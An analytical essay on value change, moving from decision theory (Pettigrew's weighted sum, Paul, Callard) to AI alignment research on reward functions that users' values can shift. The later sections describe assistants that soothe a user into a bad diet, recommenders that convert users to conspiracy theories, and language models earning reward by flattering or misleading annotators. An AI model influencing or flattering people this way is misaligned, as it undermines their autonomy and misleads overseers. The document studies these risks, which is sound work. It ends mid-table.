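On Chang's theory, someone who commits to an option changes what she values by an act of will. Values also change without such an act, and people can sometimes predict the change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends and knew that a child would leave him less of it. But he had watched friends become parents, and some came to value time with their child more than time with their friends, though they liked those friends as much as ever.

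Expected utility theory assumes one utility function, but a person whose values will change has at least two. Suppose staying childless is better by Pettigrew's present values, but adopting is better by the values he would have as a parent. He could know every fact about adoption and still not know which values to use.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires that people draw on when they decide. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2021), she thought some big decisions change this base in a crucial and irreversible way. A cost-benefit calculation would then rely on the outlook that the choice will change. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes these cases, where an event after the choice transforms the person, from cases where the choice itself does.

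Asking what the later self will prefer doesn't always help, because the later self may prefer whichever option the person rejected. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the finished book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

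### Paul on not knowing what it will be like

L. A. Paul thinks prospective parents face another difficulty, which would arise even if they knew which values to use. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers people who choose in the way that guides for prospective parents recommend. They imagine what having a child would be like for them and compare it with remaining childless. She argues that this method can't produce a rational choice, whichever option they pick:

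1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each relevant outcome.
2. The outcome that matters here is what it will be like for her to have her own child.
3. She can't know what that is like until she has one.
4. So she has no acceptable grounds for giving the outcome a value, and can't compare the options.

The third step relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience "epistemically transformative", because nothing else could have taught Mary the same thing. An experience is "personally transformative" if it changes what it is like to be a person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is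 usually only epistemically transformative, but having a first child is, for most people, both.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, but Paul says these rules don't help. The "maximin" rule, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires the values of the outcomes. A traveller who has never tried Vegemite can list "it tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome without knowing how disgusting it would be. Paul would attribute a correct guess to luck.

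*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) takes the opposite view, that people can decide rationally whether to try to have a child. The weakest part of Paul's argument is the move from step 3 to step 4. Someone who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what it is like, but she has excellent grounds for giving it a low value, since other people report great pain. Paul points out that reactions to a first child range from elation to postnatal depression, and says a prospective parent can't reasonably narrow the range of possible values. Paul's argument gives her good reason to distrust her imagination, but other parents' reports, together with facts about her own health, income and support, should still narrow the range somewhat.

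Better evidence would not solve Ullmann-Margalit's problem. Suppose a perfect preview let someone feel exactly what parenthood would be like for her. She would learn how much she would value it as a parent, but she would still have to decide how much those values should count while she doesn't hold them.

### Callard on aspiration

Paul's prospective parents are unsure what they would come to value. Agnes Callard studies aspiration, her term for setting out to acquire a particular value. Her main example is a student who takes a music class to appreciate classical music more than she does now. If she already appreciated it fully, she wouldn't need the class, but if it meant nothing to her, she would seem to have no reason to go. In an interview in Leiter Reports, *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard says she wants to explain how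 people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

Callard answers that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully appreciate. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), such a person knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes these reasons as having two faces. The near face is something that appeals to the student now, which might be an evening out with a friend. The far face is the value of the music, which only the person she will become can fully see. Callard concludes that a theory of choice at a single moment can't capture the rationality of aspiration, which extends over time.

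Callard contrasts aspiration with "self-cultivation". For example, someone who joins a gym to become healthier hopes to develop a taste for exercise, but she already understands the value of health. Callard adapts a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why aspiration is harder to explain. If the new value follows rationally from a person's old ones, she was already committed to it and hasn't created anything new in herself, but if it has no rational connection to them, it isn't her own doing.

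Her solution is to reverse the usual order and let the later self set the standard for the earlier one. For the student, that later self is the music lover she is trying to become, so she can misunderstand a symphony and later see why she was wrong. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because the student's present desires can cause everything she does while the later self sets the standard for whether she is getting it right.

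One might object that the student doesn't need a special kind of reason, because she already likes the music a little, and a weak appreciation of something can be an ordinary reason to learn more about it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), a critical essay on Callard's book, distinguishes acting on a partial grasp of a value from acting on a proleptic reason. The objection explains why she attends the first class, but it less easily explains why she perseveres when the music bores her. Her weak liking gives her only a weak reason to continue, and she treats her boredom as a fault in herself rather than as evidence against the music.

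### Could it all be learning?

The simplest formal approach is to assume that a person's deepest values never change and that she only learns more about how to satisfy them. One utility function is then enough to represent those values.

In their survey *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish derived from fundamental changes of preference. The hiring committee's change of mind about Carla after discovering a forged reference would be derived. But suppose an outgoing person loses all interest in social events after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. The letter contains information, but she doesn't infer from it that parties are a poor way to get something else she wants. They count this as a fundamental change.

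George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists can explain behaviour without assuming that people's basic preferences change. On their account, a heroin user always wants the same thing, euphoria, but past use makes it harder to produce. Followers of fashion always want social distinction, which wide shoulders gave them in the 1980s and other styles give them now.

Pettigrew accepts this kind of explanation for some cases. If he enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, he should order chocolate for Friday, because throughout the week he values the pleasure of eating. He thinks that extending the explanation to careers and children would require us to say that people always value getting what they prefer at the time, and he has two objections to that.

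The first concerns Chinara, a would-be novelist who very much wants to have finished a book but will stop caring about it once she has. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so on this theory she has no reason to start. But Pettigrew thinks it is perfectly rational for her to work towards something she values now.

The second problem is that the theory makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction, so conservation work suits her and police work would frustrate her. But if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more and would end up very slightly more satisfied than in conservation. The theory therefore requires her to join, however much her values would have to change.

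Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts on the brain, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect pregnancy and growing up to change some of them too. Assuming stable preferences also complicates the model of the agent. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List point out that a theorist can always describe the options in finer detail and treat an apparent change in preference as a gain in information. But the agent must then have beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of options, which is hard to believe of a human mind. Strohmaier and Messerli still recommend trying explanations like Stigler and Becker's, because anyone can explain a puzzling choice by saying that the person's tastes have changed.

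In a more philosophical version, people learn about value itself. New parents sometimes say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. Suppose there is one correct utility function. A person's utility for an outcome is then her best estimate of its correct utility, which is the average of the utilities it might have, weighted by her credence in each, as in expected choiceworthiness.

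In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and thinks the correct value of an army career is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By 30, she will be 90% sure of one answer or the other, and will value the career at either 8.2 or 1.8. She now thinks these two estimates are equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present estimate already reflects what she expects to think later, so there is no conflict between her present and future values to resolve.

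This works only if she expects her opinion to change for good reasons. Franklin, another of Pettigrew's characters, would rather leave part of his pension to health charities than to educational ones, but he knows he will prefer education by the time he retires. He thinks both views are reasonable and doesn't expect to learn anything that favours either. Pettigrew mainly objects that the theory needs too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the theory also requires a correct answer to whether a life among books is better than a life among nature, and by exactly how much.

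### Preferences from properties

Dietrich and List offer a model in which preferences do change. An agent cares about some properties of the options and ignores the rest. Let M be the set of properties that motivate her, and P(x) the set of properties that option x has. She finds x at least as good as y exactly when

P(x) ∩ M ≥ P(y) ∩ M.

The intersection ∩ gives the properties in both sets, and ≥ ranks sets of properties. This ranking stays the same throughout her life, but her preferences change when M changes.

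Suppose that having a child brings closeness to the child, and remaining childless brings free time. The agent ranks closeness above free time, and free time above nothing. Before she becomes a parent, only free time motivates her. Having a child then has none of the properties she cares about, so she prefers to remain childless. When closeness starts to motivate her as well, she compares closeness with free time, and her preference reverses. Dietrich and List prove that, given a rich enough range of motivational states, preferences have this form if they meet two conditions. The agent must be indifferent between options with the same motivating properties, and when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it must not change.

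This model records some of the reasons behind a preference, which a bare ordering leaves out. But the fixed ranking limits which changes it can represent. Aneri cares about conformity and self-direction both before and after she joins the police, and only their relative importance changes. If the same properties motivate her throughout, her preferences in the model don't change. A theorist could divide conformity into several degrees and say that a high degree has begun to motivate her, but that is close to the fine-graining that Dietrich and List criticise. Strohmaier and Messerli note that the model also doesn't cover people who gain a preference where they had none or lose one they had.

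The model explains how the change comes about but gives no guidance on what to do about it, because it contains one preference ordering for the non-parent and another for the parent, with no strengths of preference to weigh against each other.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat the problem as a group decision. As Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, puts it, he should think of himself as a "corporate entity" made up of different selves with different values. The group's utility for an outcome is a weighted average of its members' utilities, and a person should choose the option with the highest expected value:

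V = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + …]

Each state describes how the world turns out and how the person's values develop. P(s) is the probability she now assigns to state s if she takes the option. U₁, U₂ and so on are her utilities at different times in that state, and the weights α add up to 1.

The formula averages utilities over time but uses only present beliefs about the facts. Pettigrew defends this difference by comparing the case to a group of people. If the members share values but have different beliefs, one of them can listen to everybody and then decide using her own best estimate. The others can't call this unfair, because they are all trying to find the truth. But they can complain if their values differ and she uses only her own.

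Parenthood shows how the sum works. Suppose that the present self gives having a child 2 and remaining childless 6. The later self will give her life 9 if she has become a parent and 5 if she hasn't. Ignore past selves, and let w be the weight on the present self, so that the later self gets 1 − w. The totals are

child: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

no child: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w.

The two choices have equal value when w is 0.5. She should remain childless if her present self gets more weight than that, and have the child if it gets less.

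These figures assume that she is certain how her values will change. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that parenthood won't change them and she would still score having a child at only 2. The later self's expected score for having a child then falls from 9 to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, and the recommended choice changes at a weight of about 0.32 instead of 0.5.

The result can also depend on how finely the decision-maker describes the outcomes. In a simplified version of Pettigrew's example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He scores remaining childless at 1, now and later. He now scores adopting Sophie at 2, whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and thinks the two are equally likely. But he expects that, as her father, he will become 75% sure that she is an extrovert, without good evidence, and will score adopting an extrovert at 6 and an introvert at −10.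 His later self's overall score for adopting is then 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. Both selves therefore score adopting at 2, above the 1 for remaining childless. But if he averages their scores separately for each kind of child, with equal weights, an extrovert gets 4 and an introvert −4. By his present beliefs these are equally likely, so adopting scores 0, which is less than remaining childless.

The two methods disagree because the selves disagree about the facts as well as about what matters. Pettigrew solves this by describing the outcomes in enough detail to settle everything any of the selves will ever care about. This gives a definite answer, but it is very hard to do for someone who doesn't yet know what she will care about.

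### Who sets the weights?

The formula leaves the weights open, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to them. He argues against giving any one self all the weight. If the present self had it all, nobody could have a reason to change her values unless the change served those same values. If the later self had it all, Aneri's problem would return, and any change of values would be worth making if it led to a more satisfied person.

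Between these extremes, several principles seem reasonable. A person might give less weight to selves who are further away in time, or who are less like her. In the parenthood example, suppose that the weight on the present self is 0.5 if she remains childless, but 0.7 if she has a child, because the parent would be so unlike her. Remaining childless then scores 5.5 and having a child scores 4.1, whereas the two tied under equal weights. Weighting by similarity reflects a conservative view about how to live, because it discounts the parent's enthusiasm on the grounds that she has changed.

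It is also unclear how much a person's past values should matter to her decisions. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost interest and now wants to study physics. When friends invite her to join a band, it isn't obvious that her old ambition gives her any reason to accept.

The present self is the obvious candidate to choose the weights, since she is the one deciding, but she can choose them to get the verdict she already favours. A woman who doesn't want children can pick a weight of 0.6 for that reason, while the mother she might become would have picked 0.4. The philosopher Sarah Moss put a related challenge to Pettigrew. She suggested that a person's present utilities may already include how much she cares about her values at other times, which would leave nothing to aggregate. Pettigrew replies that what someone values at a time is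 different from the values she should use to make decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't determine who should choose the weights.

She could look instead to her wishes about her own values. One of Pettigrew's examples is someone who would rather not be a parent but wishes she wanted to be one. He allows that such wishes settle some cases, but they can change too, and he sees no reason why they should always override the values they are about. Someone with such a conflict could resolve it by dropping the wish.

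### Comparing scales across selves

Each self's scale is arbitrary and, as with moral theories, rescaling one of them can change the verdict. If we double the parent's scale, her 9 becomes 18, and the total for having a child is 18 − 16w. The verdict now flips at a weight of 13/17, or about 0.76. Adding 4 to the parent's scores is just as legitimate, and moves the switch to about 0.67:

| Weight on the present self | No child | Child | Child, parent's scale doubled | Child, parent's scale raised by 4 |
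|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | **5.8** | 3.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 | **8.4** | **6.4** |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | **6.2** | **11.6** | **8.6** |
| 0 | 5.0 | **9.0** | **18.0** | **13.0** |

Bold figures mark the preferred option. At a weight of 0.6, she should remain childless on the original scale and have a child on either of the other two.

The last column may be surprising, because adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change an ordinary group decision with fixed weights. The same people judge every option, so the constant raises every total equally. Here the parent exists only if there is a child, so the constant raises only one total. Pettigrew therefore needs a common starting point as well as a common unit.

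He considers several ways to get them. One is to score every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But someone who merely imagines a more horrible outcome would then have to give it 0 and raise her scores for everything above it, including lemon ice cream. The problem is worse for parents, whose new worst outcome may be losing their child. It is absurd that this fear should raise their score for an ordinary day.

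Another method, from Harsanyi, is to imagine being each self in each situation and rank the results. For example, a childless woman would have to judge whether losing her job now would be worse than being a mother whose child had lost a job. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably when their values will change greatly, and Paul says they can't do this kind of imagining.

A third method looks for things that matter equally to both selves. Becoming a police officer presumably won't affect how much Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, so the strength of that preference could serve as a common unit. But it doesn't supply a common zero point. A whole outcome that both selves valued equally would, but every outcome includes her career, which they value differently. Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods works as it stands, although he thinks a closely related one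 does.

Some readers may conclude from this difficulty that there is nothing to compare. Pettigrew argues that strengths of desire are real, because they affect how disappointed people are and what risks they will take. This is a good reason to think that each self has stronger and weaker desires, but it helps less in comparing one self with another, for the same reason that gambles couldn't settle which committee member cared more.

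### What happens to aspiration

The weighted sum could represent Callard's music student with the same numbers as the prospective parent. She scores evenings in class at 2 and evenings at home at 6, and later she will score her life at 9 if she has learned to love classical music and at 5 if she hasn't. But if a pill could give her the same love of music overnight, the scores could be identical, and the same weights would then give the same total. Callard would treat the two cases differently, because an aspirant acquires her new value through her own work. The student struggles to stay interested and gradually comes to hear what she had been missing, whereas the pill replaces one taste with another.

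Giving all the weight to the later self doesn't represent the authority that Callard gives it, because a weight sets how much a self's scores count without representing why. The same formula would give complete control to the later self of the person who took the pill, or of someone who has joined a cult. In Callard's account, the music lover has authority because the student is trying to become her and can succeed or fail at it.

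The input is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one. The student can't say accurately how much she will come to value the music, because she only partly grasps what there is to value. She can make a rough estimate and revise it as the class goes on, perhaps from 4 to 6 and then to 9. A designer could model this as a series of decisions, which would capture some of what Callard means by saying that aspiration extends over time. But the designer still couldn't tell from the numbers whether the student was understanding the music better or just changing her mind.

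The theory that people learn about value does better on this point, since it treats the later self as better informed. Pettigrew objects that it needs a correct value for everything. A more modest version might treat the student as learning about music but treat her preference for books over nature as a matter of taste. It would defer to her later self about music and use a weighted sum for books and nature. This hybrid is closer to Callard's view than either theory is alone, but someone has to decide which changes count as learning, because the mathematics would work equally well either way. For example, a new mother may say that her baby taught her what matters, while her childless friend may attribute the change to hormones.

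How a value changes can also matter for autonomy. Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. The weighted sum has no term for who or what caused the change, so the student's scores could be the same even if a friend, an employer or a machine had steered her towards music for their own purposes.

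## Reward functions that change and can be influenced

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a machine's influence on a person's values, which Pettigrew's weighted sum leaves out. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. She later asks it for fast food. If the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a bad diet, which her earlier self might have found horrifying.

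### An MDP in which the person can change

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has a family of them:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Bob's case |
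|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the outside world | Only one |
| Θ | The person's possible "cognitive states" | Natural and converted |
| A | The machine's possible actions | Do nothing, or show conspiracy theories |
| T | The chances of moving to a new world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, given s, θ and the action a | Each action leads to one outlook for certain |
| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to a step | See the next table |

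Each reward function scores every step, including steps that happen while the person has a different outlook. Natural Bob therefore has a view about what the system should do to converted Bob, and the reverse:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while converted Bob wants it to always show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP like this one "normatively ambiguous" because no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

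Adding θ to the state would not solve this problem, although adding memory to the state let a Markov reward represent a promise. Someone would still have to decide whose score counts for a step that begins with natural Bob and ends with converted Bob. Using the score he gives at the time is one possible answer, but it is contested. Once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP with the full history in its state can reproduce it.

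A cognitive state includes values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person scores a step, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate these. This is a weakness of DR-MDPs on the meaning test. For example, when the hiring committee drops Carla over a forged reference, a DR-MDP might record a new reward function even though the committee's values haven't changed.

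### Eight objectives for Bob

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which scores count. The table gives the total under each rule for Bob over three steps, starting from his natural outlook. It covers the only two policies that matter here, which are never showing him conspiracy theories and always showing them.

| Objective | Which scores count | Never | Always | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
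| Initial reward | Those of Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Real-time reward | Those of Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Final reward | Those of Bob after the last step | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each step without the system | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must not alter how he develops | 30 | Forbidden | Never |
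| Myopic reward | Those of Bob as he is now, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Never |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer picks | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Allowed | Forbidden | Never |

Under real-time reward, the first video scores −100 because natural Bob is still the judge. Converted Bob then gives the next two videos 100 each, for a total of 100. Final reward favours conversion even more, because natural Bob never scores anything. It would favour converting him even if there were only one step.

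The objectives that protect natural Bob don't all do so for the same reason. Initial reward protects him because he starts out with his natural preferences. If he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would favour keeping him one, and the system would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Their second story uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100; when energised, she scores them at −100 and 100. Under real-time and final reward, the system nudges her. Under initial, myopic, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward, and under ParetoUD, it leaves her on the couch. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.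 A weighted sum like Pettigrew's has the same limitation. It leaves Bob alone only if his natural self has more than about 65% of the weight, and the same weight on tired Diana leaves her on the couch too.

One could object that the model leaves out the facts that make the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that a designer could collect every relevant fact in a setting as varied as social media. Another objection is that if conversion is so terrible, natural Bob should have scored it at −1,000. But converted Bob could then raise his own score in reply, and the model doesn't limit how far either of them can go.

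Comparing scales across selves is again a problem. Suppose a person's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence creates scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns a total real-time reward of 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences the person even though both selves prefer inaction. Subtracting 20 from all of the second self's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but reduces the total for influence to 5, which is less than the total for inaction.

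Maximising initial reward can also push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward keeps encouraging him to be a poet, however unhappy he is. Under final reward, the best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently so that his ambition returns in time for him to judge the whole period by it.

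Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It considers only policies that every self rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so even ParetoUD may push Taylor towards either career. Chang would presumably object that this takes a hard choice away from the person who should make it.

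### What current training methods reward

Shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward, can remove one incentive to influence people but create another, so no single horizon removes both. With a horizon of two, converting Bob yields 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so a system that maximizes real-time reward leaves him alone. But clickbait yields more reward at first and then makes users distrust the recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead shows it and one that looks further ahead doesn't.

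Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble some of the eight objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks with reinforcement learning is close to real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Learning a user's reward function once, then training a chatbot to maximise it over long conversations, is close to initial reward. Standard training of language models on human comparisons is close to final reward, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them. On this view, a model can earn reward by flattering or misleading annotators.

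These matches depend on strong assumptions. The match for language models, for example, requires every annotator to return to the same state of mind before reading each response. Flattery also has a simpler explanation, since a system would learn to flatter annotators who had always liked flattery. The comparison is most useful as a warning about what a method would reward if its users could change.

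Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, but one bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere. The examples can't show how often such cases arise in real systems. The conclusion also covers only objectives that add up scores for steps. Carroll and colleagues note that in their model nobody can directly score the change from one reward function to another. Natural Bob can object to the videos, but he can't say that he would accept the same change if it came from a good argument.

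### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that a realistic account of human values must let them change. She distinguishes replacing a value, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally, from adding a new one or refining an old one. Someone refines honesty, for example, by extending it from not saying false things to not deceiving people at all. A change is genuine only if the person could have developed differently.

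Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and don't begin life with a complete picture of the world. They sometimes meet situations on which they have no view, and forming one changes their values. Ammann rejects the objection that the person had the value all along in latent form, because a child who hates violence could become a pacifist, or could come to support a state strong enough to suppress violence, depending on what she experiences. That is convincing about the child, but new situations don't always require new values. Someone who has always cared about suffering can condemn a newly invented weapon on the same grounds as an old one. Ammann might count this as refinement, in which case her notion of value change includes much that others would call applying a value.

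*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, adds the premises that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values develop. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on which values result. She asks how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The student who chose her music class passes this test, while someone who was indoctrinated into the same taste by a cult fails it. A user whose video feed gradually made her obsessed with music is a mixed case, because nobody forced her but the feed may have weakened her ability to stop.

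The opposite danger is that a system keeps people's values from changing, which is easier to miss because nothing seems to happen. If the school's screening system ranks applicants by last year's criteria, the committee may never meet the applicant who would have taught it to value patience.

### Writing legitimacy as a constraint

Could a designer turn this test into a constraint? A DR-MDP has no actions for the person, so the designer would have to add at least one, such as "stop", and then require that

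π(do nothing | s, θ, stop) = 1.

This means that the system must do nothing once the person says stop, whatever her state or the state of the world. The constraint is easy to check and would improve many products, but it doesn't capture Ammann's test, because it guarantees that the person can stop the system but not that she can still judge whether she should. After the first video, Bob is a conspiracy theorist and no longer wants to stop. The music student doesn't want to stop either, once she loves the music.

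Legitimacy also depends on the past, but θ describes only the person's present outlook, so the student and the cult member could have the same θ. Including the whole history in the state would distinguish them, because it would record that one attended classes and the other was indoctrinated. The history of a DR-MDP, however, contains only the states of the world, the machine's actions and the person's cognitive states. Unless the designer adds more variables, it shows that Bob's scores changed after a video, but not whether he weighed the evidence or was too tired to resist the video.

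Even a richer history would not record whether someone could have stopped, because that depends on what would have happened if she had tried. Suppose two users go through identical steps and neither tries to leave, but the system would have let only one of them go. Any rule that scores histories must give both the same score. A constraint on legitimacy therefore has to apply to the system's policy, including what it would do if the person objected. Constrained real-time reward already has this form, since it compares how a person develops with how she would have developed without the system. But it forbids every influence on her values, including welcome ones.

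### Change or noise?

All of these rules also need a way to tell when someone's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for changes by repeatedly asking people the same moral questions. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes.

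The analysis covers 404 of the 1,410 participants. These 404 passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly divided. Benavoli and colleagues' model of forced choices predicts roughly this pattern, so some of the switching may come from people who had no settled preference to change.

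Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). They divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. When they trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both ways than for the 147 who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

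Any model predicts inconsistent people badly, even if every inconsistency is a mistake, so the difference in error rates isn't evidence of moral change. The growth in errors over time is better evidence, although tiredness could also contribute to it. The 6% to 20% figure combines switches within and between sessions. Someone who gives a different answer a few minutes later probably hasn't changed her values, so reporting the two rates separately would have helped.

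Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should probably ignore the change if the participants were tired and follow it if they had reached a clearer view. Giving more weight to recent answers, as some methods do, is right only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't contain enough information to distinguish the two explanations, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. A system that estimated a new θ after each session would have the same problem, since θ would change in both cases.

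### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the idea that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They assume that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction with other people and with tools. Their model has five variables at each time t:

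| Variable | What it represents |
|---|---|
| x | The state of the world |
| θ | The person's preferences, in layers |
| b | The person's beliefs about the world |
| a | The AI's action |
| m | The way the system presents information and options, which its designers control |

Separating b from θ removes one weakness of the DR-MDP, because the discovery of a forged reference can now change the committee's beliefs and leave its deepest values alone. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five requirements, four of which Kanwal and Tran write as mathematical constraints:

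- **Inner coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict between layers, such as between what someone wants tonight and the kind of person she wants to be.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person must not regret what happened too much.
- **Bounded influence:** the system must not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
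- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not be expected to make her factual errors worse.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. This one has no formula yet.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories typically give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. Reflective endorsement protects Bob less, because it relies on the judgment of the person he has become, who is delighted with the change. A tight limit on influence protects Bob but also leaves Diana inactive. None of these constraints helps much with the cult member, whose love of music involves no factual error.

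The formula for bounded influence also has a gap. It measures the distance between the average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Both Δ(t) at each step and its total over time must stay below set limits. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1 and a moderate user is at 0. A system that was equally likely to push her to either extreme would leave the average at 0, so Δ would be zero and the constraint would allow it. Constrained real-time reward would detect the change because it compares the probabilities of all outcomes.

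Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave much unspecified, including the layers, the distance measure, the limits and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already addicted, because helping her means changing where she is heading. Each of these choices requires a judgement about which changes are good, and making those judgements visible is part of the paper's purpose.

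A more basic assumption is that everyone has a true level of well-being over time, which the system can estimate but never observe. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct reward function of this kind exists. Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. The kidney study suggests that inferring θ from behaviour would be hard.

### A simulated society of assistants

The models so far involve one person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. Each person's values, V, are a list of 60 numbers. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, M, and a further list, E, represents the values best suited to current social conditions. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate towards the person's present values:

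M becomes M + λ(V − M).

The person's values move as well:

V becomes V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration.

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about its user, w is how fast the user learns from the world, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, M. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that it is a kind of influence. Because M is an average of the user's past values, the assistant always pulls her back towards them.

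Suppose E moves at a steady speed. The equations then imply that the user lags behind it by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With the paper's usual settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and leaving out social influence and random exploration, we can also calculate how well she recovers from a single sudden change in E:

| Assistant's influence, α | Lag behind steady change | Share of a sudden gap left after 120 steps |
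|---|---|---|
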